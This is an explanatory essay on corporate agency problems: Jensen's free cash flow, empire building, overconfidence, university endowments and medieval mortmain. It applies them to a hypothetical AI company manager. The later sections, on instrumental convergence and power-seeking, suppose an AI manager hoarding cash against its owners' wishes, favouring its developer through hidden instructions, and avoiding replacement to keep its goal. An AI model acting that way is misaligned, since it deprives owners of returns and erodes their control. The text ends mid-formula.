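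The developer could bring this about by training the system to favour its products, or by adding an instruction the firm never sees. Hadfield and Koh note that developers generally hide the standing instructions they attach to users' requests. It could also happen unintentionally, for instance if the training data contained far more of the developer's documentation than of its rivals'. Either way the manager gains nothing, so its own agency rent is zero. The owners are in much the same position as the landowner whose steward let a farm too cheaply, since the contract is genuine, the firm needed the service, and the accounts are accurate.

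Stocker and Lehr expect users with technical skill and their own data to be better protected, because they can build or adapt AI systems for themselves. A small firm that rents a standard AI manager has less protection. They also point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts and depends on it, and the more harm it can do if it later goes wrong. A firm whose AI manager saved it money on the first hundred contracts may give the next one little scrutiny.

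The person who profits could also work inside the firm. Jensen and Meckling say that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, since a chief executive can't fully control the people below. Replacing the chief executive with an AI manager leaves those people in place and may give one of them the job of writing its instructions. A finance director could tell it to buy only from a list of approved suppliers that included his sister's company. He could also tell it to keep two years' wages in the bank, which would make his job safer at the owners' expense. If the shareholders complained, he could truthfully say that the AI manager had made each decision and had nothing to gain from it.

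## Why do human managers hold cash and expand when owners would rather be paid?

A manager can gain from keeping money in the firm, even without taking any of it. A chief executive who spends the year's surplus on buying another company then runs a bigger business and may earn more for doing so. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that economists had paid too little attention to this conflict between managers and owners over payouts. His short article changed how economists thought about dividends, according to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025).

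### More cash than good projects

Jensen's theory concerns free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project expected to earn at least the cost of capital. The invented firm with £10 million to spend and only £2 million of sound projects had £8 million of free cash flow, and its owners would have been best off receiving all of it.

Suppose a younger firm also has £10 million but has good projects that would take £15 million. It has no free cash flow, and its owners want it to keep all its cash. It must raise the other £5 million from lenders or new shareholders, who will study its plans first and may refuse. The manager of the older firm can pay for a bad project without asking anyone. The conflict is therefore worst in firms with more cash than good projects, because that is where owners would gain most from a payout and outside investors have little chance to insist on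 one.

Firms with plenty of cash also tend to face weak competition. Their surplus often comes from something rivals can't copy, such as a broadcasting licence, so they can waste money for years without failing, whereas a firm whose rivals sell at close to cost has to be efficient to survive.

Jensen gave several reasons why managers would rather keep the cash. Paying it out leaves them with fewer resources, and so less power, and makes it more likely that they will have to ask investors for money later. Growth increases their power, and executives' pay tended to rise with sales. Firms that reward middle managers with promotions instead of bonuses also have to keep creating senior posts, which is easier in a growing firm. Jensen cautioned in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, a longer version of the argument, that the link between pay and sales did not prove that growth caused the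 higher pay.

Executives had little of their own money at stake. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) cites a calculation by Jensen and Kevin Murphy that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. At that rate, an executive who wasted $10 million of the owners' money would lose $32,500, which a pay rise for running a larger company could easily offset.

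### Why a promised dividend is weak

A manager who wants to reassure owners can pay out this year's surplus but will still control next year's. The manager can also announce a "permanent" dividend increase, but Jensen considered such promises weak because no contract obliges the firm to keep them.

Investors had distrusted retained profits long before Jensen. In their manual *Security Analysis*, Benjamin Graham and David Dodd valued a share at *M*(*D* + 0.33*E*), where *D* is the expected dividend, *E* is expected earnings and *M* is a multiplier. A pound of earnings adds 1.33*M* to the value if the firm pays it out, because it counts in both terms, but only 0.33*M* if the firm keeps it.

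Jensen thought debt was a stronger commitment to pay out cash than a promised dividend, provided the firm did not keep the money it borrowed. Suppose the older firm borrows £50 million at 8% and uses it all to buy back shares. The owners receive £50 million at once, and the manager must then pay lenders £4 million a year in interest, which is half of the firm's £8 million free cash flow. Cutting a dividend usually makes the share price fall sharply, but if the manager misses an interest payment, the lenders can take the firm to a bankruptcy court. The firm can also give shareholders the debt directly in exchange for their shares, so that the former shareholders can take it to court themselves if it misses a payment.

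A heavily indebted firm may go bankrupt in a bad year even if its business is sound, so Jensen recommended borrowing only up to the point where the next pound of debt would do as much harm as good. He thought debt mattered less for fast-growing firms, which have no free cash flow to waste and regularly have to ask investors for money anyway.

The main evidence for this part of the theory came from share prices. When firms swapped debt for ordinary shares, the price of the remaining shares rose by an average of 21.9% over two days. When they did the reverse, the price fell by 9.9%. Jensen compared the theory with 32 such averages, covering dividends, share sales, buybacks and exchanges, and it fitted all but three.

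Interest payments reduce a firm's tax bill, so some of the gain from debt may be a tax saving. But share prices also rose when firms exchanged ordinary shares for preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend but give the firm no tax advantage. Investors may also have taken a buyback as a sign that managers expected good profits, which would raise the share price even if nobody had been wasting money.

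Part of the case for debt would still apply to an AI manager, because interest payments take cash out of a manager's control whatever the manager wants. The threat of bankruptcy is less certain to work, since it would affect an AI's behaviour only if the AI's goals gave it a reason to avoid bankruptcy.

### The oil companies

The oil industry was Jensen's main example. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies expanded because they expected further rises. Then people used less oil, and exploration costs and interest rates went up. The industry ended up with too many refineries and too much oil in reserve, but its profits were still high.

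A company can have high profits and poor investment prospects at the same time. An old well that produces oil for $2 a barrel earns far more when the price goes from $3 to $30, but a new well in a harder spot might produce it for $35 a barrel. (These costs are invented.) A company with many old wells would then be very profitable but lose money on every new one.

In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 leading firms in a business magazine's survey. They continued to spend heavily on exploration and development. A study of 30 large oil companies, cited by Jensen, found that such spending earned less than 10% a year before tax between 1982 and 1984. Estimates of the value of the oil produced per dollar spent ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. At those rates, a company that spent $1 billion on exploration would lose its owners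 at least $100 million, and perhaps more than $400 million.

Shareholders in oil companies seem to have noticed that managers were spending too much on expansion. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced more spending on exploration and to rise when they announced less. In other industries, share prices tended to rise when firms announced more investment, so investors were not simply impatient for cash.

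But valuing oil in the ground requires a forecast of its price. Executives who expected prices to rise again would have valued the same reserves much more highly, and could have approved the drilling in good faith.

The companies also bought businesses outside oil. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric and the office equipment maker Vydec. Sohio, Arco and Amoco all bought mining companies. Jensen ranked these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade. He put this down partly to bad luck, since the minerals industry collapsed, and partly to the managers' lack of experience outside oil. But he thought the acquisitions may have wasted less than further drilling would have, because the money at least went to the acquired companies' shareholders, though not to the shareholders of buyers like Mobil.

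Some oil companies began returning more cash to shareholders, often under threat of takeover. Phillips, Unocal and Arco bought back 25% to 53% of their shares and cut investment, and their shareholders gained 20% to 35%. But Diamond Shamrock bought back only 6% of its shares, cut its dividend by 43% and raised its exploration spending by $100 million a year. Its market value fell by 2% on the day it announced these changes.

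### What happened after 1986

*The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (Jensen, 1993) extended the argument well beyond oil. Companies often need to shrink because technology has improved. Longer-lasting tyres, for example, left the industry with more factories than it needed. Jensen concluded that boards had largely failed to make companies shrink in time. Stulz reports his estimate that General Motors' spending on research and equipment during the 1980s exceeded the rise in its value by $100 billion. That figure probably overstates the waste, because a carmaker has to spend a good deal just to stay in business, and General Motors might have lost even more value if it had spent less.

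Stulz accepts the core of the theory but stresses that it depends on a firm's opportunities. The oil companies would probably not have bought retailers and mines if they had had good projects of their own. Acquisitions in general also turn out better than the oil cases suggest. Stulz and two colleagues found in 2005 that some buyers lose enormous sums for their shareholders, but the buyer and the target together usually gain. Stulz disputes some writers' claim that Jensen later recanted, and presents Jensen's later work on integrity and long-term value as a development of the same ideas.

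Payouts have risen since Jensen wrote. Kahle and Stulz, in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, found that listed American industrial companies paid out more than three times as much a year between 2000 and 2019 as between 1971 and 1999, after inflation. Higher profits accounted for 37% of the increase and higher payout rates for the other 63%. The later firms were older and larger and had more free cash flow, and they also paid out a larger share of it.

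The sums at stake are large. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004) studied 25 of the largest long-standing dividend payers in the United States in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*. In 2002 these firms held $160 billion in cash, or 6% of their assets. If they had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion, or 51%.

Managers in the 2000s presumably wanted money and status as much as those of the 1970s did, yet they paid out more. So personal wants alone can't determine how much owners receive. The same manager may pay out more or less depending on pressure from investors, the terms of the job and the age of the firm.

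### Corporate wealth and growth for its own sake

The oil evidence shows where the money went but much less about why managers sent it there. Jensen quotes a 1984 study by Gordon Donaldson that looked at managers' aims directly. Donaldson studied 12 large American companies in detail and concluded that their managers were maximising what he called corporate wealth rather than the value of the firm. He defined corporate wealth as "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes", which includes cash and whatever the firm could still borrow.

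A manager with this aim will dislike payouts even when they cost the owners nothing. If a firm pays out £1 million of idle cash, the owners are no poorer, but corporate wealth falls by £1 million. Borrowing to buy back shares also reduces it, by using up credit that the managers might have wanted for their plans. The definition doesn't mention the managers' own consumption, so a manager could maximise corporate wealth on a modest salary or none at all. Donaldson's managers were human, though, and may have valued the purchasing power partly for the status it gave them.

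Economists had suspected managers of preferring size to profit since at least the 1950s. William Baumol (1959) proposed that managers maximise sales, as long as they make enough profit to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a firm can make £10 million of profit on sales of £50 million, £6 million on sales of £70 million, or £1 million on sales of £80 million. The owners would choose the first option, but if they will accept a profit of £6 million, Baumol's manager will choose the second. The £4 million of profit given up goes on things like advertising and lower prices, so customers may get some of it and the manager need not get any.

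Robin Marris (1964) proposed that managers maximise the firm's growth rate, limited mainly by their fear that a low share price will attract a takeover. Oliver Williamson (1964) thought they valued a large staff, perks and money to invest as they pleased. Both theories, like Baumol's, describe empire building, the expansion of a firm beyond the size that is best for its owners. An AI manager could behave as Baumol's or Marris's theory describes because it was instructed to. If told to maximise sales while keeping profit above £6 million, it would behave like Baumol's executive without caring about size or anything else.

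### Which motives need personal wants?

The table sorts the usual explanations for why managers keep the money. Prestige is often added to Jensen's list. The last column gives possibilities, some of them speculative.

| Motive | How keeping the money helps | Does it need personal wants? | Possible counterpart in an AI manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Executives' pay tends to rise with sales | Yes | None, unless its target or training rewards growth |
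| Promotion | A growing firm has more senior posts to fill | Yes, but they can be the staff's | Human staff who want promotion bring it plans for expansion |
| Prestige | People admire those who run large firms | Yes | A habit of favouring size, learned from human writing |
| Power | More money makes more plans possible | No | Cash makes most assigned goals easier to reach |
| Freedom from outside funders | Nobody can refuse or delay a plan the firm can pay for itself | No | The same advantage |
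| Job security | Reserves and new projects protect managers' careers | Usually | Avoiding replacement, if being replaced would stop it reaching its goal |

An AI manager most clearly lacks the motives of pay and prestige. But power and freedom from outside funders are useful to anyone with a plan, including a manager who wants nothing personally. Personal and practical motives are hard to separate in a human executive. Someone who asks for a larger reserve to protect the firm's strategy may sincerely believe in the strategy and also enjoy being in charge of it, so we can't learn from studies of people how much of the hoarding would stop without the enjoyment.

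Owners can also benefit from spare cash, as Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed in 1984. Suppose the managers know that the firm's shares are worth 25% more than their market price. A new project would make the owners £1 million better off but needs £5 million. If the firm sells new shares to raise the money, the buyers pay £5 million for shares worth about £6.25 million, and the existing owners lose more on the sale than they gain from the project. If the firm already had £5 million in the bank, it could fund the project without selling shares.

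Myers and Majluf assume that managers act in the shareholders' interest. Jensen replied that managers often use the freedom that spare cash gives them for other purposes, and that beyond some point more spare cash makes the firm less valuable. An AI manager that served its owners would fit the assumption better than most people, and its owners could reasonably let it keep more cash. But a manager that was merely accumulating corporate wealth could make the same case for a reserve, and the owners might not be able to tell which kind of manager they had.

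### The quiet life

If managers want to build empires, a manager who no longer fears the owners should expand the firm. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested this using laws that many American states passed in the 1980s and early 1990s to make hostile takeovers harder. Each law protected companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one belonging to a Delaware company and the other to a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. The local economy would affect both factories, but the law would protect only the Delaware company's managers.

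Wages rose in the protected firms, by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff. The firms closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and neither their size nor their capital spending changed significantly. Productivity fell, and so did the return on capital, by nearly 1%. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that poorly supervised managers may prefer a quiet life to expanding their firms. Closing or opening a factory means hard decisions and conflict, and managers may raise wages to avoid conflict with workers.

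*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) found that wages, input costs and overheads also rose after the laws, but only in industries with little competition.

Later work has questioned how much difference the laws made. By the mid-1980s the Delaware courts had approved the "poison pill", a device that lets a board dilute an unwelcome bidder's stake until the takeover becomes too expensive. If boards could already block takeovers, the new laws may have added little protection. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, Karpoff and Wittry (2018) showed that a law's effect depended heavily on court decisions, other laws and the defences a firm already had.

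Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, found little evidence that state antitakeover laws changed what companies did. States passed these laws in different years, so the usual statistical method can give wrong results, partly because it compares firms affected by a later law with firms already affected by an earlier one. Baker used methods designed to avoid this problem.

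Baker's results weaken the evidence that managers prefer a quiet life, but they don't show that managers want to build empires. If the laws barely protected anyone, their effects don't show what protected managers want. The quiet-life result may also be compatible with Jensen's theory, which predicts overexpansion only in firms with free cash flow. Bertrand and Mullainathan averaged over manufacturers of all kinds, so overexpansion by a few cash-rich firms could be too small to detect in their results.

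If human managers avoid hard decisions because they want a quiet life, an AI manager that does not mind work or confrontation should do better. It could close a failing factory without dreading the confrontation. It is less clear that it would, because developers train many AI systems to be agreeable to the people they deal with, who might include the factory's staff.

### Overconfidence

Managers can also waste money while trying to serve the owners. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, assume a chief executive who wants only to maximise the value of the current shareholders' stake but overestimates the returns on new projects by a proportion Δ.

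Let *R*(*I*) be the true expected return from investing an amount *I*, and *R*′(*I*) the return on the last pound. For simplicity the interest rate is zero, so the owners want investment to stop when the last pound brings back exactly one pound, or *R*′(*I*) = 1. The overconfident executive believes that the last pound brings back (1 + Δ)*R*′(*I*), and so carries on until

*R*′(*I*) = 1/(1 + Δ).

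An executive who overestimates returns by 25% keeps investing until the last pound brings back only 80p. The executive thinks every one of these investments is worthwhile and would say so to any shareholder who asked.

This holds when the firm has enough cash or can borrow safely. If the firm has to sell shares to invest, the same executive thinks the market undervalues those shares and would rather cut investment than sell them too cheaply. An overconfident executive's investment should therefore rise and fall with the firm's cash more than other executives' investment does.

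To test this, Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they persistently held their share options too long or kept buying more of their company's shares. Share options make up much of a chief executive's pay and give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Since chief executives' jobs and wealth already depend heavily on one company, cautious ones should use their options and sell the shares once the price has risen far enough. The executives classed as overconfident did not beat the stock market on average by holding on, so they were probably not acting on inside information.

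In a sample of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, investment followed cash flow more closely under overconfident executives. The effect was strongest in firms that depended on selling shares to raise money. Investment also followed cash flow more closely under executives with engineering backgrounds, and less closely under those with finance backgrounds.

*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared the options measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. The executives it classed as overconfident had many of the traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence. They also tended to score lower on general ability, and less able executives also tied investment more closely to cash. Some of what looks like overconfidence may therefore be lack of skill, which, like overconfidence, doesn't require a selfish motive.

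However, investment that rises with a firm's cash is not always excessive. In Malmendier and Tate's model, an executive who overrates the firm's existing business even more than its new projects will invest too little, and investment will still rise with cash. Their results therefore support the mechanism but don't show how much money overconfident executives waste.

The oil figures give a rough idea of how much overconfidence could explain. A drilling programme that yields 90 cents of value for each dollar spent looks worthwhile to an executive who overestimates its value by 12%, which is an easy mistake to make about the price of oil. At 60 cents, the executive would have to overestimate by 67%. Honest error therefore explains the milder losses more easily than the worst ones, although executives in the late 1970s may have been that optimistic. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner (2009), in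 *Corporate Payout Policy*, a review of the research, judge that biases such as overconfidence plausibly have a major effect on payouts.

Overconfidence matters more for an AI manager than most of the motives in the table because it requires no wants. Malmendier and Tate point out that giving managers a bigger stake in the firm won't cure it, since overconfident executives already believe that the owners will benefit. They suggest a more active board or limits on the use of the firm's own cash. Some causes of human overconfidence, such as having one's fortune tied to the company, would not apply to an AI manager, but others might. So much else affects a firm's results that it is hard to judge, even afterwards, whether anyone is good at picking projects, and an AI manager would have the same trouble learning from its mistakes. It may also have learned how to assess projects from business plans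 written by people trying to get them approved.

### Keeping cash because the target says so

A manager can also hoard cash because of how the firm measures success. Many executives try to raise earnings per share, which is the firm's profit divided by the number of its shares. *max EPS Payout Policy* models what an executive who cared only about this figure would do with spare cash.

Suppose two firms each have £1,000 of spare cash and 100 shares priced at £100 each. The first firm earns £200 a year from its business and the second earns £1,000. Either firm could put the cash into safe bonds paying 4% or use it to buy back ten shares.

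| | Earnings per share if it buys bonds | Earnings per share if it buys back shares |
|---|---|---|
| Firm earning £200 | £2.40 | £2.22 |
| Firm earning £1,000 | £10.40 | £11.11 |

An executive who wants to maximize earnings per share will never return cash while the firm's shares are so expensive relative to its earnings that buying them back raises earnings per share less than putting the cash in safe bonds. If the shares are cheap enough, the same executive will pay the cash out. Owners gain nothing when the firm buys bonds for them, because they could have bought the same bonds themselves.

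The executive in this example calculated correctly and followed the target, and nobody was greedy, lazy or overconfident. An AI manager with the same target would also keep the £1,000.

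## Do organisations accumulate when nobody may pocket the surplus?

Nonprofits such as charities, museums and most private universities may make a profit, but they may not distribute it to the people who control them. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint. Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, point out that a nonprofit has no shareholders, and that donors who think it holds too much cash can't make it give any back. Its managers can only spend the money or keep it. They still draw salaries, so they are not free of personal wants, but they have less to gain from a large surplus than a business owner would.

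### Why universities save

In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, Hansmann (1990) asked why rich universities save so much. An endowment is a fund that a university invests, usually spending only the returns. In 1988 Harvard's was worth $4.2 billion and Yale's $2.1 billion. Hansmann guessed, very roughly, that Yale's endowment was worth about as much as all its buildings, books and art. When a university adds money to its endowment, it has less to spend on current research and students.

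Universities accumulate endowments partly because many donors give money on condition that the original sum is never spent. But in 1985 about 34% of the average university's endowment carried no such condition, so the university had chosen to keep that money. Large American foundations are a clearer case. Few of their founders forbade them to spend the capital, yet most foundations still don't spend it. They cannot be saving to impress future donors either, since most will never receive another gift.

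The economist James Tobin gave the best-known defence of saving in 1974, when he described trustees as "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". Trustees assume that the university will last forever and want to treat every generation of students equally, so they spend only as much as the fund can sustain indefinitely. (Hansmann notes that Tobin may have been describing the trustees' view without endorsing it.) Yale estimated that its investments returned 4.5% a year after inflation, and aimed to spend 4.5% of the fund each year.

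Hansmann found this defence weak. Future students will probably be richer than today's, so fairness would favour borrowing from them. Saving might still do more good overall. At the 4% that endowments had typically earned after inflation, a dollar grows to about $7 in fifty years, while incomes growing at 2% a year nearly triple. But that argument is about efficiency rather than fairness, and it holds only if shares and bonds return more than the university's own research and teaching, which also bring benefits over decades. Tobin's rule also leaves out the future gifts that a university can usually expect.

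Yale spent less than its rule suggests, because it kept adding new gifts to the fund. After subtracting those gifts, it withdrew less than 4.5% of the fund in every year but one between 1920 and 1985. In the 1970s its costs rose and its budget stopped growing, but its net withdrawals averaged only 2.2% a year. Share prices had fallen, which made it a bad time to sell. An outsider would have struggled to see the saving in the accounts, because Yale recorded money added to the endowment as spending. Its budget therefore balanced to four significant figures every year from 1980 to 1985 while it put away millions.

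Yale's budget grew even faster than its endowment, however. The endowment was nearly eight times the annual budget in 1920 and only three times in 1985. Between 1986 and 2009, the opposite happened at American universities that award doctorates, where the average endowment grew by 8.7% a year and the average budget by 6.4%.

Hansmann considered several less principled reasons for saving. Professors and administrators may want a reserve that protects their jobs, but the largest endowments seem far bigger than that requires. Trustees mostly come from business and understand investments better than teaching. The size of a fund is also much easier to measure than the quality of an education. Hansmann suspected that some trustees had come to treat a growing endowment as the goal and the university's academic work as a means to it, much as Donaldson's executives pursued corporate wealth. Universities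 may also save out of habit, with younger ones copying older ones. He concluded that universities had given surprisingly little thought to what their endowments were for, but not that the endowments were too large.

### Payouts after a loss

If an endowment is a reserve for hard times, a university should draw on it more heavily when money is short. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, tested this on about 200 American universities that award doctorates, using payouts from 1993 to 2009. The period includes the collapse of technology shares and the financial crisis. (Here a payout is money that the endowment hands to the university.)

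Most universities set the payout from their endowment by a formula, such as 5% of the fund's average value over three years. Averaging protects the university from a sudden cut. Suppose an endowment is worth $90 million, $100 million and then $80 million at the start of three successive years. The average is $90 million, so the formula gives $4.5 million, or 5.6% of the current $80 million. If the managers pay out only $4.2 million, they have paid less than their rule requires, even though that is still more than 5% of the fund's current value.

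Brown and colleagues found that universities paid out less than their rules required after losses. They compared public universities with other public ones in the same state and year, and private with private. An investment loss of 10% was associated with payouts about 11% lower, and a gain of 10% with payouts only 3% higher. They could reconstruct the payout formula exactly for 69 universities. When one of these lost a sum equal to 10% of its annual budget, it paid out less than its formula required, by between 0.47% and 0.57% of its endowment. For example, a university with a $1 billion endowment and a $1 billion budget that lost $100 million on its investments would hold back about $5 million that its formula required it to pay out.

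Prompt cuts after losses could be consistent with Tobin's defence, because a smaller fund can sustain less spending, but the same reasoning calls for equally prompt increases after gains, and these mostly did not happen. The law did not explain the cuts either. Many states restricted spending from gifts that had fallen below their original value, but the results barely changed when Brown and colleagues allowed for this. They reported the same lopsided response in the 2014 published version.

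The cuts came almost entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. Presidents may dislike leaving a smaller fund than they inherited. They may also want to protect their pay, which earlier research had found depends partly on the endowment's size. Only 12% of the observations fell within that 10% range, so this finding is less secure than the main one.

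The losses hurt students and staff. After a loss equal to 10% of the budget, the number of tenured and tenure-track professors fell by 2.9% in the first year and a further 6.1% in the second, relative to similar universities. Universities also cut secretaries and maintenance workers, but Brown and colleagues found no effect on the number of administrators.

### Do the managers gain?

Core and colleagues looked for signs of private gain in the tax returns of 8,727 American nonprofits, mostly in health and education, between 1992 and 2001. They estimated the endowment each organisation would be expected to hold, given its size, field, location, how much its income varied and whether it could borrow, and called anything above that excess. The quarter of organisations with the largest excess paid their chief executives about 8% more than the rest did, after allowing for size and fundraising.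 These organisations also spent 1.8 percentage points less of their budgets on charitable programmes and 0.4 points more on paying officers and directors.

At an organisation spending $20 million a year, those differences come to about $350,000 less for programmes and $80,000 more for the people at the top, so less than a quarter of the shortfall appears as extra pay. Some of the remaining $270,000 may have gone on perquisites, such as a light workload, that don't show up in tax returns. In the terms used for companies, the visible agency rent is much smaller than the agency cost. This calculation leaves out any good the organisation could have done with the excess endowment itself.

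These results do not prove that large endowments cause high pay. The model explained only about 24% of the variation in endowments, so some of what looks like excess may meet a need the model left out. Better managers might also both build larger funds and earn more, although Core and colleagues thought this unlikely because organisations with such funds seemed less efficient.

Most of these organisations were not saving for a large project either. Of those that entered the top quarter for excess endowment, 62% were still there five years later, and those that stayed expanded their programmes only slightly faster than others. *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"* (Calabrese and Gupta, 2019) confirmed that excess endowments were unrelated to growth in programmes. Unlike the original study, it found that organisations with lasting excesses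 added more fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. A new building may serve students or patients well, or it may be another way of accumulating.

Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2017) make a similar complaint about universities. They accept that a university short of good projects can sensibly invest in financial markets for a while, with an implicit promise to spend the money on its own work later. But they argue that even after decades of growth, the promised spending never seems to happen.

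Governments sometimes try to limit accumulation. American law requires private foundations to spend at least 5% of the value of their investments each year, but sets no such minimum for universities. *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) describes proposals in 2025 to raise the tax on some American university endowments from 1.4% to 21%.

### Poor monks, rich monasteries

Medieval monks faced a stricter rule than any university president. The Rule of Saint Benedict, which most monasteries in medieval England followed, forbade a monk to own anything, even a book or a pen. It placed no such limit on the monastery, which could hold land forever and never had to divide it among heirs.

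In thirteenth-century England, when a tenant died without heirs, the land went back to the lord, a right known as escheat. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave or sold land to one could not recover it this way. In the *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* ("mortmain" means "dead hand"), Edward I complained that religious men had been acquiring land without the lords' permission, and that the lords were losing their escheats and the services that tenants owed for the defence of the realm. The statute banned such transfers on pain of forfeiture. The immediate lord had a year to seize the land, the next lord up had a further six months, and if all the lords failed to act the king would take it.

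According to the statute, the monks and clergy had been buying land as well as receiving it as gifts. Gifts therefore can't account for all the accumulation, since somebody in the monastery had to decide to spend its surplus on more land. But the statute presents the side of the landlords, who were losing money. It followed decades of their complaints, and *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (2012) describes the motives behind it as many and complicated. The law is good evidence that religious houses were gaining land, but not that they had more than they could use.

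The vow of poverty did not stop some monks, especially abbots, from enjoying their abbey's income. Benedict's Rule required the abbot to eat with guests and pilgrims, and by the twelfth century many abbots had a household and estates separate from those of their monks. Jocelin of Brakelond, a monk at Bury St Edmunds, wrote that Abbot Samson stocked parks with game and kept a huntsman and hounds, more for the benefit of important visitors than for his own pleasure. An abbot with no taste for hunting could still spend the abbey's money on it because his position seemed to require it.

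The Chinese state seized the wealth of Buddhist monasteries in 845, and Henry VIII seized that of English monasteries in the sixteenth century. Hansmann attributes both seizures partly to a feeling that the monasteries had become too rich for the services they provided. The Chinese monasteries had turned much of the country's valuable metal into religious images, so others could not use it. A modern endowment does less harm in this respect, because the companies whose shares it buys can use the money.

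### Donors and owners

The managers of these universities and monasteries all had something to gain from a rich institution, whether a salary, a secure job or good meals. So these cases don't show how much an organisation would save if its managers wanted nothing for themselves. But both kinds of institution kept accumulating under rules that stopped anyone from taking the surplus, so such a rule is not enough to get the money spent.

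A university also has no owners to shortchange. Its students may be worse off when it saves too much, but they have no claim to the money, and many donors like to think their gifts will last forever. Shareholders do have a claim to their company's money, and they can vote against directors who hoard it. This may matter more than whether the managers can profit from the cash. Core and colleagues cite a study of ordinary companies in which 39% of those in the top quarter for excess cash were still there five years later, compared with 62% of the nonprofits. Company executives usually have more ways to benefit from spare cash, yet their companies were less likely to hold on to it. The two studies measured excess differently, and companies can also lose cash through bad acquisitions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

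If this is right, owners' power to demand payment would protect them more than an AI manager's lack of personal wants would. Owners who had exchanged their voting shares for non-voting shares would have about as little power to demand payment as a university's donors, but unlike donors they would presumably still want a return.

An AI manager has no career to protect and no guests to impress, so some of the reasons universities and abbeys accumulated would not apply to it, but Hansmann's other explanations might. An AI manager that learned from the records of cautious institutions could copy their habits. If its owners judged its success by the size of its reserves, it could come to treat dividends as a loss. Or its owners might tell it to keep the company alive forever. It could then adopt something like Tobin's rule, preserving the capital and paying out only what the company could sustain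 indefinitely, even if the owners would rather have closed the business and taken the cash.

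## Would an AI manager gather resources as a means to its assigned goal?

An AI manager told to keep a company alive forever has a reason to hold on to money. Most other instructions have the same effect, because a firm with more cash can open more shops, hire better engineers or survive a longer slump. Payouts reduce that cash, so the manager has a reason to avoid them even if it wants nothing for itself. Gathering resources because they help with some further goal is called instrumental accumulation.

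The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepted the idea but thought the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns without feeling an urge to, because not filing would cause trouble and get in the way of things they care about. An AI manager could similarly keep cash because not having it would get in the way of its assigned goal.

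Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent's final goals are the ones it values for their own sake. Bostrom argues that some things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

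People gather resources largely for comfort and status. Bostrom thinks a machine with no body and no rivals would still have reason to keep gathering them, because it could always use more for backups, defences or further calculation. Even a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips might never stop, because once it had made them it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if checking had no downside for the machine, it would have no reason to stop.

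### A reserve with no upper limit

The paperclip example has a close counterpart in business, shown here with invented figures. Suppose a firm with no cash reserve has an 8% chance of failing this year, and each £1 million it holds in reserve halves that chance. Failure would cost the owners £10 million. As in the earlier example of idle cash, each £1 million in reserve costs them £30,000 a year in lost interest.

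| Reserve | Chance of failure this year | What the last £1m saves the owners, on average |
|---|---|---|
| £1m | 4% | £400,000 |
| £4m | 0.5% | £50,000 |
| £5m | 0.25% | £25,000 |
| £10m | 0.008% | About £800 |

The owners want the manager to keep no more than £4 million, because the fifth million costs them £30,000 and saves them only £25,000. A manager told only to make failure as unlikely as possible will keep the fifth million and every million after it. It could truthfully say that each one makes the firm safer.

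Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the chance of success, however slightly, promotes a goal, then the tenth million pounds promotes the firm's survival. But if the owners had said that a 99% chance of survival was enough, the manager could have stopped at £3 million.

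Bostrom also allows that gathering resources may not be worthwhile, especially for an agent with equally strong competitors. An agent may also do better if others can trust it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it. Similarly, a firm that pays dividends reliably may find it easier to sell new shares, so a manager that expects to need outside money has an instrumental reason to pay them. That reason is weakest in a firm that already has more cash than it needs, which is where Jensen expected human managers to waste the most.

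### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. They model an agent that moves between a limited number of situations, called states. A reward function gives each state a number, which represents how well that state serves the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The power of a state *s* measures how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

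Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

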